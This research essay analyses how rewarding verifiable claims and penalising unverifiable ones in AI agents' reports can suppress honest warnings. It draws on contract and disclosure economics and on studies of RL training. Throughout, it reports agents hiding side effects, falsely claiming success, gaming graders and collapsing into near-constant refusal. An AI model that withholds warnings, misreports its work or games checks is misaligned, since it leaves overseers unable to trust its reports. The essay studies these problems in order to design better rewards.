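The migration report contained one supported statement and five unverifiable ones. With s = 1 and u = 0.2, it scores 1 − 5 × 0.2 = 0, the same as an empty report. If the agent keeps only "All 42 tests pass", the report scores 1.

Two of the five deletions would do the reader little harm. "Testing went well" adds nothing to the test results, and "No other service is affected" is a reassurance that the agent's evidence can't justify. The other three deletions would keep the reader from learning about deleted files, a possible failure of the nightly export and a doubt about time zones. The checker deducts 0.2 for each of the five sentences.

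Suppose the agent is 95% sure that its script deleted the two index files, because a configuration file it had read listed both. A lenient checker might accept this indirect evidence, so let q be 0.1. The deletion notice then earns 0.1 × (0.95 − 0.05) − 0.9 × 0.2 = −0.09 on average, so the agent scores better by leaving it out. If q is zero, the checker can't reach a verdict, so the agent loses 0.2 whether it is certain of the deletion or has invented it.

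The penalty does give the agent a reason to keep records that support its reports. If the agent had listed the shared directory before running the script, the log would have supported its notice. This helps when the agent can foresee what may go wrong. But side effects are often surprises, and an agent that thought to list the directory might well have noticed that the script would delete files there. The penalty is therefore likely to most discourage reports of side effects that the agent didn't anticipate.

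### What the reader wants to hear

The person reading the report has a different bar for how likely a warning must be to be worth acting on. Suppose the reader gains 9 by acting on a true warning, because it prevents damage, and loses 1 by acting on a false one, because the checking is wasted. Acting on a warning with probability p of being true then gains the reader 9p − (1 − p) on average, which is positive when p is above 0.1. In general, this bar is the loss from a false alarm divided by the sum of that loss and the gain from a true warning.

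With s = c = 1, the agent's bar for reporting a claim is at least 0.5. So even if the checker settles every claim correctly, the agent withholds warnings with credences between 0.1 and 0.5 that the reader would want. A penalty for unverifiable claims widens this range. At q = 0.2 and u = 0.2, the agent withholds every warning with a credence between 0.1 and 0.9.

The designer can close much of the gap by rewarding supported warnings more. With s = 9 and c = 1, the agent's bar matches the reader's at q = 1 and rises only to 0.18 at q = 0.2 with u = 0.2. But if these rewards applied to the whole report, an agent that thought there was a 15% chance that all 42 tests had passed would gain by saying that they had. The checker would therefore have to recognize warnings and score them separately, and an agent could earn 9 points for each trivial problem it presented as a warning. A larger s also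 doesn't help when q is zero, because the agent never receives it.

### "May fail" and "will fail"

"The nightly export will fail" is a claim about the export that its result will prove true or false. "The nightly export may fail" mainly tells the reader what the agent thinks now. If the agent thinks there is a 30% chance of failure, "may fail" is accurate, whereas "will fail" would overstate the danger and saying nothing would hide it.

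At best, the checker sees whether the export failed. It can't see the 0.3, so it must choose a reading of "may":

- If it treats "may fail" as "will fail" and waits for the export to run, it contradicts the honest agent 70% of the time, and the warning earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average.
- If it treats the sentence as "a failure is possible", the sentence is true of almost any export, and the agent can earn a point by adding it to every report.
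- If it declines to judge the sentence, the agent loses 0.2.

In the last two cases, the agent would score the same whether its credence was 0.03 or 0.6. In the first, it would score well only for warnings it thought more likely than not to come true. The doubt about time zones raises the same problem.

An agent can sometimes replace a doubt with a statement about its evidence. A complete command log can support claims such as "I did not run the export" or "I did not compare the timestamps." A penalty that encouraged such statements would do some good, but they leave out how worried the agent is. Most migrations leave dozens of things untested, and a reader with an hour to check them needs to know which ones the agent considers risky.

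### What silence comes to mean

When an agent withholds warnings, the reports without warnings become less informative too. Suppose side effects occur in 10% of runs, and an honest agent warns in 70% of the runs with a side effect and 5% of the runs without one.

Out of 1,000 runs, 100 then have a side effect. The agent warns in 70 of these and stays silent in 30. In the other 900 runs, it gives 45 false warnings and stays silent in 855. So 30 of the 885 silent runs, or 3.4%, have a side effect. A reader can reasonably skip checking the silent runs and concentrate on the 115 with warnings, of which 61% have a side effect.

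If the penalty suppresses every warning, all 1,000 runs are silent and 10% of them have a side effect. A reader who still takes silence to mean a 3.4% risk underestimates the risk by a factor of three. If the penalty suppresses half of the true warnings and half of the false ones, 6.9% of the silent runs have a side effect.

With the values of 9 and 1, acting on the honest agent's warnings is worth 70 × 9 − 45 = 585 per 1,000 runs. After full suppression, the reader loses that value. To find 70 side effects without warnings, the reader would have to check about 700 runs at random instead of 115.

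Developers could not tell from the reports that an agent had stopped giving warnings. Leaving out a warning adds no false statement and lowers the share of unverifiable claims, so developers who tracked only the checker's verdicts would see an improvement. They could detect the missing warnings by planting side effects and counting how often the agent mentions them.

### Paying for what is easy to measure

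Economists have studied a similar problem in the pay of teachers and builders. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, ask how an employer should pay a worker who divides attention among several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. One of their examples is a teacher who teaches basic skills, which tests measure, and higher-order thinking, which the tests don't. If the tests measured basic skills without error, the best bonus per unit of measured performance would be

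α = B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂.

B₁ is the value of a little more teaching of basic skills, and B₂ is the value of a little more teaching of higher-order thinking. The fraction C₁₂/C₂₂, which comes from the teacher's cost of effort, is the amount of higher-order teaching the teacher gives up for each extra unit of basic-skills teaching. The bonus should therefore equal the value gained on the measured task minus the value lost on the unmeasured one. Suppose a unit of basic skills is worth 1, a unit of higher-order thinking is worth 3, and the teacher gives up half a unit of higher-order thinking for each unit of basic skills. The formula then gives 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the employer should pay no bonus for test scores. Errors in the tests strengthen the case for a weak bonus, because they make a risk-averse teacher's pay uncertain.

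Holmstrom and Milgrom also explain why contracts for home remodeling seldom include a bonus for finishing on time, even though delays are common and costly. In their model, the contractor is willing to do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage and has no preference about how to divide it between speed and care. Any bonus for speed makes the contractor focus entirely on speed. If the job is worthless without care, the best contract pays a fixed wage, even when the contractor doesn't mind risk.

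*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) applied this lesson to rewards for AI systems, concluding that designers should sometimes not reward an easily measured outcome if they can't reward other important ones. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) builds on the same economics to explain how AI systems exploit flaws in their rewards. In agent reports, making supported claims is the measured task, while raising warnings and doubts goes unmeasured.

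The comparison with teachers is imperfect in two ways. A teacher has limited hours, but an agent can usually add a warning without removing a supported claim, so rewarding supported claims should displace few warnings unless the report has a length limit. However, the teacher's employer pays nothing for higher-order thinking, whereas the penalty reduces the agent's reward for including unverifiable warnings. It therefore discourages them even when they don't compete with anything else.

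Both arguments assume that some of the unmeasured work would happen without a reward, as Holmstrom and Milgrom say explicitly about teachers. For the arguments to apply to an agent, it would need to tend to volunteer warnings already, a habit it might have picked up in earlier training. If it doesn't, the penalty has no warnings to suppress, though it would make the habit harder to teach later.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's work also suggests a remedy. They find that an employer who can split the work between two people should give one the tasks that are easiest to measure, with strong incentives, and give the other the rest. A developer could apply this idea by separating the claims that the checker scores from doubts, which would be exempt.

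### Would a small penalty remove only filler?

A defender of the penalty might accept all this and propose a very small u, arguing that the sentences most worth removing have little value to anyone, so a slight penalty should remove them while important warnings survive. The table partly supports this. Reducing u from 0.2 to 0.02 lowers the bar at q = 0.2 from 0.90 to 0.54, and the penalty then silences truths the agent is certain of only if q is below about 0.02. A small penalty does little harm to claims that the checker has a fair chance of settling.

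A small u doesn't help the claims that the checker can't settle. An agent gains nothing from making them under this reward, so any positive u makes silence better. The size of u may not matter much to how strongly training discourages these claims. In its usual form, GRPO, the training method described earlier, divides the differences in reward within a group by their standard deviation. If the attempts in a group differ only in whether they include the deletion notice, a penalty of 0.01 has the same effect as one of 0.2. A small u has a small effect only when other differences in reward are larger.

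A reward from another grader could save an important warning. Suppose one grader adds 0.1 for filler that sounds successful, and another adds 0.5 for a warning that a reader would find useful. Any penalty u between 0.1 and 0.5 would then remove the filler and keep the warning. But if graders prefer reports that look successful, as Smyth and colleagues think plausible, the warning may lose reward while the filler gains it. No value of u can then remove the filler and keep the warning, because the same penalty applies to both. The defense works if some other part of the reward already favors useful warnings, since the unverifiability penalty can't distinguish them from filler.

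It is also doubtful that unconfirmed sentences are mostly filler. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) compared two ways of choosing which of a model's own claims to keep as training text. One kept claims that an outside document supported. The other used a probe of the model's internal activations to keep claims the model seemed to believe. The paper tested three models with about 7 billion parameters on three subjects: biographies, plots and medical terms. Both methods kept the same number of claims, so neither could do better just by producing shorter texts.

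Training on the claims that the model seemed to believe produced the more accurate model in all nine combinations, even though the training text contained more claims that the documents didn't support. In Mistral-7B's biographies, 76.6% of claims were accurate, against 69.5% with the outside filter. Some gaps were tiny, such as 59.2% against 59.1% for Llama-2's plots.

These results suggest that the claims a checker can't confirm differ from the claims a model disbelieves, and that discarding every unconfirmed claim can throw away useful material. The evidence is indirect for agent reports because the models are small and old, the training copied selected text instead of applying a penalty, and the researchers trained the probes on the outside checker's labels. A model may also be confident but wrong about what its own script did.

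### Can readers treat silence as bad news?

The other defense is that readers will adapt. If an agent has a reason to hide problems, readers should assume the worst when it says nothing, which gives the agent a reason to speak. Economists call this argument unraveling, and it has respectable theoretical support.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller with a closed box of between 0 and 100 apples. The seller knows the number and can't lie about it, but may say nothing or say only "at least six". A buyer who hears "at least six" should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. A buyer who hears nothing should conclude that the box is empty. Knowing this, the seller reveals the true number. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and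 Bad News*, proves a general version of this result for a salesman who can conceal facts but can't misreport them. Buyers respond with "extreme skepticism", and the salesman's best strategy is to disclose everything that bears on the purchase.

Both results depend on statements that buyers can verify at no cost. Grossman excludes a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, because "best" is too vague to check. The unverifiability penalty applies to exactly the statements that the theory excludes. An agent that had caused no side effects would want to distinguish itself from a silent agent that had caused some. Its natural statement is "No other service is affected", but the checker can't confirm that either, so the agent would lose 0.2 for saying so. In Grossman's example, the seller with a full box starts the unraveling by proving that it is full, but the agent with the clean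 run has no such proof.

The apple seller also cares what the buyer thinks because the buyer sets the price, whereas an agent's reward comes from its graders. A reader's skepticism changes the agent's behavior only if it affects the grading, for example if graders give a lower score to a report with no information about side effects.

Milgrom points out another strong assumption, that buyers can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." In his model of buyers who can take in only a few facts, the salesman reports the most favorable ones, and buyers assume only that the missing facts are no better than the worst one they heard. A short summary of a long agent run can also include only a few facts.

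Silence is harder still to interpret if the sender may have nothing to disclose. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) offers two theories of why managers withhold information that would change their company's share price but not its future earnings. In one, investors don't know whether a manager has any information. For example, suppose half of the apple sellers have never counted their apples, every number from 0 to 100 is equally likely, and buyers pay a price equal to the number they expect. Silence no longer means an empty box, because the seller may not know what's in it. A seller who has counted 41 apples or fewer now does better by saying nothing. Buyers who reason correctly expect about 41 apples in a silent seller's box. That estimate is right on average, but buyers can't tell whether a particular silent seller has an empty box or just hasn't counted.

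An AI agent's reader is in the same position. In the earlier example, even the honest agent gave no warning in 30 runs with a side effect, presumably because it hadn't noticed, and in 855 runs without one. If the penalty suppresses all warnings, a skeptical reader can correctly assume a 10% risk but still can't tell which runs to check. Treating every silent run as a warning means checking all 1,000. The reader then gains 9 for each of the 100 side effects and loses 1 for each of the 900 clean runs, for a net benefit of zero, compared with 585 from acting on honest warnings.

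Readers can sometimes find out afterward what the sender knew. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, suggest that if investors learn bad news elsewhere and managers then disclose that it isn't as bad as investors feared, the managers reveal that they were withholding information. Similarly, if a user discovers the missing index files and the agent immediately replies that the script deleted only two and that both can be rebuilt, the agent may well have known this when it wrote the report. But it could also have worked this out only after the user asked. To tell which happened, a developer would need a record of what the agent knew earlier.

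## Have models lost honest disclosure under training rewards?

No known experiment has penalized unverifiable claims in agents' reports and counted the true warnings lost as a result. The prediction that such a penalty would silence honest agents therefore rests on calculations of their incentives and on experiments that each test only part of the prediction.

*Honesty Is a Race* comes closest to counting the true statements lost. When the reward for counterexamples was very large, its two code models ended up calling about half of all correct programs buggy. The study's main honesty measure would not have revealed this, because it counts only the share of buggy programs that the model calls buggy, so a model that calls everything buggy scores 100%. But the reward never penalized the answer "correct"; it only rewarded the answer "buggy" more. The model also had to pick one of the two verdicts,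 whereas an agent writing a report can leave a warning out.

### Admissions of failure when only the answer counts

Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, studied a habit of honest reporting under a reward that did not depend on it. Their main task was Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle in which a model must combine four numbers, using each once, to reach a target. A program can check any answer exactly.

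They first taught a small model, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, to admit failure by training it on 1,000 worked examples, 135 of which showed a failed search and ended by admitting it. They then ran 300 steps of reinforcement learning in which only a correct answer earned reward. A failed attempt earned nothing, whether it ended with an admission, a false claim of success or no comment at all.

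The researchers repeated this training 20 times and gave each resulting model 20 puzzles that the starting model had tended to fail. The trained models solved between 34% and 49% of their attempts. When they failed, they admitted it between 26% and 90% of the time. The standard deviation across runs was 3.9 times as large for admissions as for solving. Other models and a second task, finding the shortest path through a grid, gave similar results:

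| Model and task | Training runs | Attempts solved | Failures admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 20 | 34–49% | 26–90% |
| OLMo-2-1B, Countdown | 20 | 38–49% | 7–90% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, shortest path | 20 | 46–61% | 0–99% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Countdown | 19 | 15–56% | 0–77% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, Countdown | 8 | 30–62% | 6–63% |

The last two rows are weaker evidence because solve rates also varied a lot. The 32B model was not specially trained to admit failure and did so because the prompt asked it to. Its admission rates are also underestimates, since the counting program looked only for a fixed list of phrases. A calibration against independent readings put the range at 17% to 100%. For the 1.5B model, counting much looser wordings as admissions cut the standard deviation from 0.185 to 0.113, so some of the spread came from changes in phrasing.

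On average, the 1.5B models admitted their failures almost as often after training as before. The starting model admitted 68% of its failures, the trained models averaged 63%, and ten of the 20 runs ended above the starting rate. But the rate varied so much between runs that a developer who trained once and looked only at the solve rate could not have told whether the model admitted a quarter of its failures or nine tenths. Longer training may lower the rate further. Feng and colleagues continued three of the 1.5B runs to 600 steps, and the phrase counter then found admissions in 4%, 0% and 0% of failures (10%, 16% and 22% with the loosest count). However, five 7B runs still ranged from 0% to 92% at that point, so there is no general trend.

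Across the 1.5B runs, an average of 18% of failures ended with a false claim of success and 14% ended with no comment. A mismatch penalty would apply only to the false claims.

Very small differences in training could change the outcome. Six runs used the same random seed, data and objective, and differed only in how the computer grouped its calculations. In exact arithmetic their gradients would have been the same, so only rounding differed, yet their admission rates ranged from 19% to 85%. In another test, ten continuations from one saved point halfway through training ended with rates from 11% to 88%.

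This instability also affects behavior unrelated to admissions. The researchers trained a model to write "Thanks for the question" in half of its examples, with nothing in the prompt indicating when. After reinforcement learning, the phrase appeared in anywhere from 0% to 90% of answers. When a marker in the prompt determined whether to write it, the model followed the rule perfectly in 19 of 20 runs. Feng and colleagues conclude that behavior drifts when training specifies it only loosely. In small tests, not all other model families showed a large spread, and Phi-4 kept admitting failure at a high rate in three runs. The risk should therefore be measured in each training setup.

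### Why an unrewarded admission can still lose ground

A reward that doesn't depend on whether a model admits failure can still make such admissions less likely. GRPO scores each attempt relative to its group's average and applies that score to every word of the attempt. Suppose three of eight attempts solve a puzzle and earn 1 each, while the rest earn 0. The average is 0.375, so each failed attempt scores −0.375. Training then makes the whole failed text less likely, including an accurate closing sentence such as "No exact solution turned up."

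Feng and colleagues found that this credit counted against failure reports in all 517 groups where it could apply. That follows from the arithmetic, because the reports occur in failed attempts, which score below the average of any mixed group, so it doesn't show how much the credit matters. To measure this, they shielded the words of the report from the signal. In a pilot with three pairs of runs, shielding raised the admission rate by 19 percentage points on average. Three larger experiments, with 15, 20 and 20 pairs, gave changes of +5, +5 and −1 points, none distinguishable from zero. The pilot probably overstated the effect, although the larger Countdown experiments don't rule out a gain of 10 points or more. Removing the negative credit from failed attempts did not make the runs more alike either, and it reduced the solve rate by about 6 points.

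An unverifiability penalty would add much more direct pressure against honest disclosure. In Feng and colleagues' setup, an admission and a false claim of success in the same group both score −0.375, so training favors neither. If one failed attempt lost 0.2 for including an honest warning, the group average would fall to 0.35. That attempt would score −0.55 and the other failed attempts −0.35, so training would favor failing without a warning over failing with one. The experiment therefore shows how easily a model can lose an honest habit when training neither rewards nor penalizes it, but it doesn't test what happens when honesty is penalized.

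Countdown failures are also easy to verify. A checker could confirm every accurate admission of failure by doing the arithmetic, so a reward for supported claims would encourage those admissions. The same reward would not encourage the deletion notice in the migration example, because a checker has no similar way to confirm it.

Rewarding admissions directly can work, but only if the model still produces some. In experiments with programming tasks, Feng and colleagues found that a reward for accurate failure reports had no effect once the model's sampled attempts no longer included any. So if a developer finds after training that a penalty has removed all warnings, changing the reward might not restore them, and the developer would have to teach the habit again with examples.

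Telling the model that it has failed may not be enough to make it admit the failure. The researchers stopped failed attempts where a report could begin, then let the model continue. Inserting a paragraph break, which usually preceded a report in the training examples, raised admissions from 76% to 83%. Adding a message that a verifier had found the answer wrong produced no clear further gain. Supplying the first two words of an admission added about 14 points. This suggests that, at least in this format, the model often just didn't start the admission, and that a form with a space for failures might elicit admissions that are missing from free-text reports.

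### Anchoring the model to its earlier self

Feng and colleagues had more success with a general restraint, which they call reference anchoring. They kept a frozen copy of the starting model and penalized the trained model for drifting away from it, but only on answers that were wrong and correctly formatted. For each token (a word or piece of a word) in such an answer, the penalty is proportional to

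β(eʳ − r − 1), where r = log(probability under the starting model / probability under the trained model).

The penalty is zero when the two models give a token the same probability, and it grows as the probabilities diverge. If the trained model is ten times as likely as the starting model to write a token, r is −2.3 and the part in brackets is 1.4. The researchers set β to 0.04.

| Setting | Spread of admission rates, without anchor | With anchor | Change in solve rate |
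|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 0.189 | 0.089 | −6.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, shortest path | 0.349 | About 30% of that | −8.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Countdown | 0.281 | 0.090 | +6.9 points |

The spread is the standard deviation across runs. Slower learning explains part of the improvement in the first row, since an unanchored model stopped early, at about the same solve rate, had a spread of 0.139. Anchoring also led the 7B model to admit 84% of its failures, up from 52%. False claims of success fell from 27% to 14% of failures, and silent failures fell from 21% to 2%. This is the most encouraging result in the study, but it comes from one model on one task, and average admissions hardly changed in the 1.5B Countdown runs.

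The loss in solving ability may be hard to avoid for the smaller model. Anchoring only the 16 tokens around the start of the report had no detectable effect, though that may have been too few to matter. Anchoring only the failed reasoning before the report roughly halved the spread and lowered the solve rate by about 6 points, much like the full anchor. The model was learning to solve puzzles from the same reasoning that kept admissions stable.

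One advantage of anchoring for agent reports is that nobody has to define a good warning. But it preserves whatever the starting model did, so it helps only if that model already gave honest warnings. If combined with an unverifiability penalty, anchoring would counteract the penalty's effect without removing the cause, and no one has measured which influence would be stronger. An anchor that applies only to failed attempts would also not preserve warnings in the report of an otherwise successful migration.

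### What rewards for factual writing taught models to do

Factuality training comes closer to penalizing unverifiable claims, because several of its rewards count a claim without evidence as an error. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce five such methods, first in their original setups and then on one common model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They could not fully reproduce any of the published results. On the common tests, no method substantially improved on the model before factuality training.

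The loss of honest uncertainty is clearest on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that are hard for a small model. Before factuality training, Llama declined to answer 81% of them. Two training methods drastically reduced that share. FactGRPO, as Amatya and colleagues call it, uses the three-part reward of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues. FAITH estimates whether the model knows an answer and is meant to reward it for refusing when it doesn't. Both methods first train the model to imitate example answers, then apply the reward.

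| Stage of training | Declined | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before factuality training | 81.2% | 3.4% | 15.4% |
| FactGRPO, after imitation | 41.6% | 5.4% | 53.0% |
| FactGRPO, after the reward | 41.4% | 5.2% | 53.4% |
| FAITH, after imitation | 0.1% | 4.6% | 95.3% |
| FAITH, after the reward | 0.0% | 4.9% | 95.1% |

Almost all the damage came from the imitation stage. FAITH's examples were short answers from question-answering sets, and a model that copies them learns to answer everything. The reward for refusals then had almost no refusals to reinforce, which fits Feng and colleagues' finding about reports that disappear from the samples. Training for factuality destroyed honest uncertainty in these cases, but they aren't evidence that a penalty on unsupported claims did it. FactGRPO's effect also depended on the questions. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, it raised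 the share of questions the model declined to answer from 11% to 37%, while accuracy fell from 42% to 23%.

FAITH also made answers extremely short. The starting model's biographies averaged 274 words, and the FAITH model's averaged three. The average number of supported claims fell from 12.0 to 0.4. FAITH still had the highest precision of any method on biographies, 37%, because a one-word answer contains little that can be wrong. FAITH's reward can give credit to incomplete answers, but Amatya and colleagues attribute the brevity mainly to the short training examples.

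KnowRL, the third method trained with an explicit reward, gives a reward of 2 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining. An attempt with probability p of being right has an expected reward of 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1, so declining is better whenever p is below two thirds. In four of Amatya and colleagues' runs, the model ended up refusing 97% to 100% of the time. A fifth run, which combined the published learning rate with an initial round of imitation, refused only 0.2% of the time. The same reward therefore led to almost constant refusal or almost none, depending on the starting model and the size of the training steps. This is a good reason to distrust any prediction about agent reports based on the reward formula alone.

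The KnowRL model that its developers released shows how a score can hide such a change. Its reported accuracy on 500 SimpleQA questions rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, but that measure excludes refusals. Refusals rose from 10% to 93%, and correct answers fell from nine to two. Amatya and colleagues' own version had the opposite problem on biographies, which KnowRL's reward was not designed for. It made slightly more claims than the starting model, and its precision fell from 35% to 28%.

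FactGRPO's reward gave credit for true but irrelevant filler, much like the answer about Leon Wildes. When one trained model had no information about the garden designer Diego Suarez and described garden designers in general, it scored 0.93 out of 1 on the precision part of the reward and zero on the relevance part. Across biographies, the average reward rose with the number of irrelevant claims. Such claims appeared in 36% of the FactGRPO model's biographies, the lowest share among the methods that wrote at length; the highest was 46%. Despite the incentive, training did not visibly increase filler, but it ran for only about a tenth of the published number of steps.

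Format mattered too, because FactGRPO's reward is −1 for any answer whose reasoning is not in the required form. Amatya and colleagues scored every model's answers with every method's reward. FactGRPO's reward gave higher scores to its own model's answers only because all the other models' answers failed the format check.

Two of the researchers independently judged 300 claims against the retrieved evidence. Where they agreed, the checker, VeriScore, was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. The other 35% had adequate support, but a reward based on VeriScore would have penalized them anyway. The sample was balanced across types of verdict, so 35% isn't an estimate of the error rate for ordinary text. Still, penalizing every claim a checker fails to confirm can punish claims it should have confirmed, as well as those for which the evidence is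 missing.

Amatya and colleagues trained each method once on the common model, adjusted only a small set of added parameters, and usually trained for less time than the original developers. Their results are better evidence of which shortcuts a reward leaves open than of how the methods rank. None of the tasks required a model to report side effects of its own actions.

### Judges that doubt an honest reporter

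An agent's warnings also depend on how a judge treats them. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* tests this with a game. In each round, a player picks one of two options, exactly one of which scores a point, and a source reports the result. After round 4, the winning option may have changed, the source may have started reporting the opposite of every result, or both or neither may have happened.

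If the reports suddenly reverse, either the payouts swapped or the source began to lie, and the reports alone can't show which. The prompt therefore includes one verified record, which gives the true result of round 5 or round 6. A source that starts lying keeps lying, so comparing the record with the report for that round is enough to tell which happened. The model answers with one letter for "accurate" or another for "opposite".

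| Model | Honest source judged a liar, payouts unchanged | Honest source judged a liar, payouts swapped | Lying source caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 16% | 24% | 93–94% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38% | 58% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 26% | 48% | More than 99% |

The 38% is the most convincing of the high error rates. The study set conditions in advance to check that a model could read the prompts, and under the strictest reading of those conditions, the other three figures for the two largest models don't qualify. The 72B model, by contrast, answered perfectly in the unchanged case when the prompt stated the answer. It could therefore read the question, but it often failed to draw the conclusion from the record.

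Irrelevant details had a large effect. In the unchanged case, the 72B model cleared the honest source 84% of the time when the record concerned round 5 and 40% when it concerned round 6. Llama did worse after seeing confirming evidence. It got 96% right when the prompt said outright that the source had not started lying, but 71% when the prompt also included a record that agreed with the source.

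If a checker made this mistake with 38% of true claims and no other mistakes, the credence above which making a claim raises the expected reward would go from 0.50 to 0.81 (with a reward and penalty of 1). But the game is a poor model of a real checker. It allowed only two verdicts, so a doubtful judge could not answer "unverifiable". The models had to answer in a single token, so they couldn't compare the record with the report in writing. They were also older open-weight models, far weaker than the one behind FaithDetector. The game does show that a judge can be good at catching liars and still treat honest sources unfairly, so a developer should measure both.

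### Do judges mark down hedged wording?

Even a judge that accepts an agent's claims may give it a lower score for expressing doubt. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2025), Lee, Hwang and colleagues found that language-model judges penalize markers of uncertainty, according to *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026).

That finding concerns judges that see only text. Access to the agent's environment might help, since a judge could then check the work instead of relying on its tone, but it was not enough in one example from *Grounded but Not Immune*. A judge confirmed that all 200 rows in a database migration had arrived. When the prompt also contained a false assessment from a supposed expert, the judge still confirmed the rows but failed the migration, scoring it 0.70 instead of 0.99.

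An agent's own doubt might have a similar effect. A judge that reads "I am not sure the time zones converted correctly" could reject a conversion it has just checked and found correct. The example doesn't test this, because the misleading remark came from an outside expert and was false, whereas an agent's doubt may be accurate.

There is also little evidence on how reward models score hedged answers. Reward models are trained to predict which answers people prefer, and developers often use them as graders in reinforcement learning. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) measured 12 kinds of bias, including length bias, and found severe bias in most of the judges it tested. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a reward model, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general-purpose model, were both highly susceptible to several kinds. Neither is from the newest generation, and a general susceptibility to bias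 doesn't show that a particular grader gives lower scores to hedged reports.

A grader that marks down doubt penalizes the same sentences as the unverifiability penalty, so those sentences are penalized twice. A developer could test for this before training by taking reports on tasks with known outcomes, adding an accurate expression of doubt to half of them, and checking whether the grader's scores fall. Adding unwarranted doubt to another set would show whether the grader distinguishes an agent that has a reason to be unsure from one that hedges everything.

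## How could openly flagged uncertainty be exempted?

With u = 0.2, an agent receives the same penalty for an honest doubt as for an empty boast. To discourage only the boast, a designer can add an exemption that waives the unverifiability penalty for claims the agent openly marks as uncertain. This mark, an uncertainty flag, can be a phrase, a number or a separate field, and it shows that the agent doesn't vouch for the claim as fact. A related rule exempts admissions of trouble whether or not the agent flags them.

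In the migration example, the agent was 95% sure that its script had deleted two index files outside the project folder. It would report this differently under each of four possible exemptions:

| Exemption | What the agent writes | What the checker scores |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge in words | "I believe the script deleted two index files, but I could not confirm it" | Nothing, whatever the verdict |
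| Stated probability | "95% likely: the script deleted two index files" | The gap between the number and the truth, if the truth comes out |
| Separate field | The same news, in a field for doubts | Nothing in that field |
| Admissions only | "I deleted two index files outside the project folder" | A supported or contradicted claim as usual, but no penalty if unverifiable |

### A hedge in words

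The simplest exemption covers sentences with phrases such as "may", "I believe" or "I could not confirm". In the migration report, the warning about the nightly export and the doubt about time zones already qualify, so the score would rise from 0 to 1 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.4. If the agent also hedged the deletion notice and dropped "Testing went well" and "No other service is affected", the report would score 1.

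A report containing only the test result also scores 1, so this exemption stops penalizing the warnings but doesn't reward them. Feng and colleagues found that an unrewarded habit of admitting failure could drift almost anywhere during training.

The designer must also decide how to score a hedged claim that the evidence refutes. If the full mismatch penalty applies, an honest "may fail" loses a point whenever the export works. If a hedge cancels the penalty but a hedged claim still earns a point when the evidence supports it, the agent does best by hedging everything. The table avoids both problems by giving hedged claims a score of zero under every verdict. An agent that hedges "all 42 tests pass" then gives up the point it could have earned without the hedge.

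A hedge still doesn't show the reader how large the risk is, and an agent could also hedge its boasts, as in "testing seems to have gone well".

### How sure should an agent be before it drops the hedge?

The designer can set this level through the size of the mismatch penalty. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose a rule of this kind for tests of language models. The instructions state a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). A model with credence p in its answer therefore earns on average

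p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

Multiplying by 1 − t, which is positive, gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t = p − t. So answering beats "I don't know" only if p is greater than t. At t = 0.9, the penalty for a wrong answer is 9. A model that is 80% sure would score 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 on average by answering, while one that is 95% sure would score 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5. For agent reports, s would be 1, c would be t/(1 − t), and a hedged claim would replace "I don't know".

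Kalai and colleagues proposed the rule because most tests reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined marked answers right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine was SWE-bench, which tests whether a model's code changes pass a project's tests. Some school and university entrance exams have long deducted points for wrong answers, and the researchers want existing AI benchmarks to do the same, with the threshold stated in each question.

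Stating the penalty may not be enough to change a model's behavior. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) told 11 leading models that they would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer and that they could abstain. On school math, medical and science questions, the models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of answers wrong. With a 100-point penalty, a model that answers every question and gets 90% right loses an average of 9.1 points per question, while one that always abstains scores 0. The models included Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi-K2, which are no longer current, so newer models may respond better.

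Mohamadi and colleagues then built the penalty into training, in a method called Reinforced Hesitation. If a wrong answer carries a penalty of λ, answering is better than abstaining when the model's credence in its answer exceeds λ/(1 + λ). They trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on logic puzzles about people who either always lie or always tell the truth.

| Fine (λ) | Credence needed | Behavior after training |
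|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | About 15% wrong, almost no abstention |
| 1, 2 or 5 | 0.50 to 0.83 | Under 2% wrong; abstains on 5–10% of easy puzzles and 60–95% of hard ones |
| 10 | 0.91 | Under 1% wrong |
| 20 | 0.95 | Always abstains |

The collapse at λ = 20 resembles what a harsh penalty did to the math model in *Honesty Is a Race*. The run at λ = 10 also nearly collapsed. The model abstained on 97% of easy puzzles around step 80, but only 10% by step 300. A developer who had stopped the run early would have concluded that the penalty was far too high.

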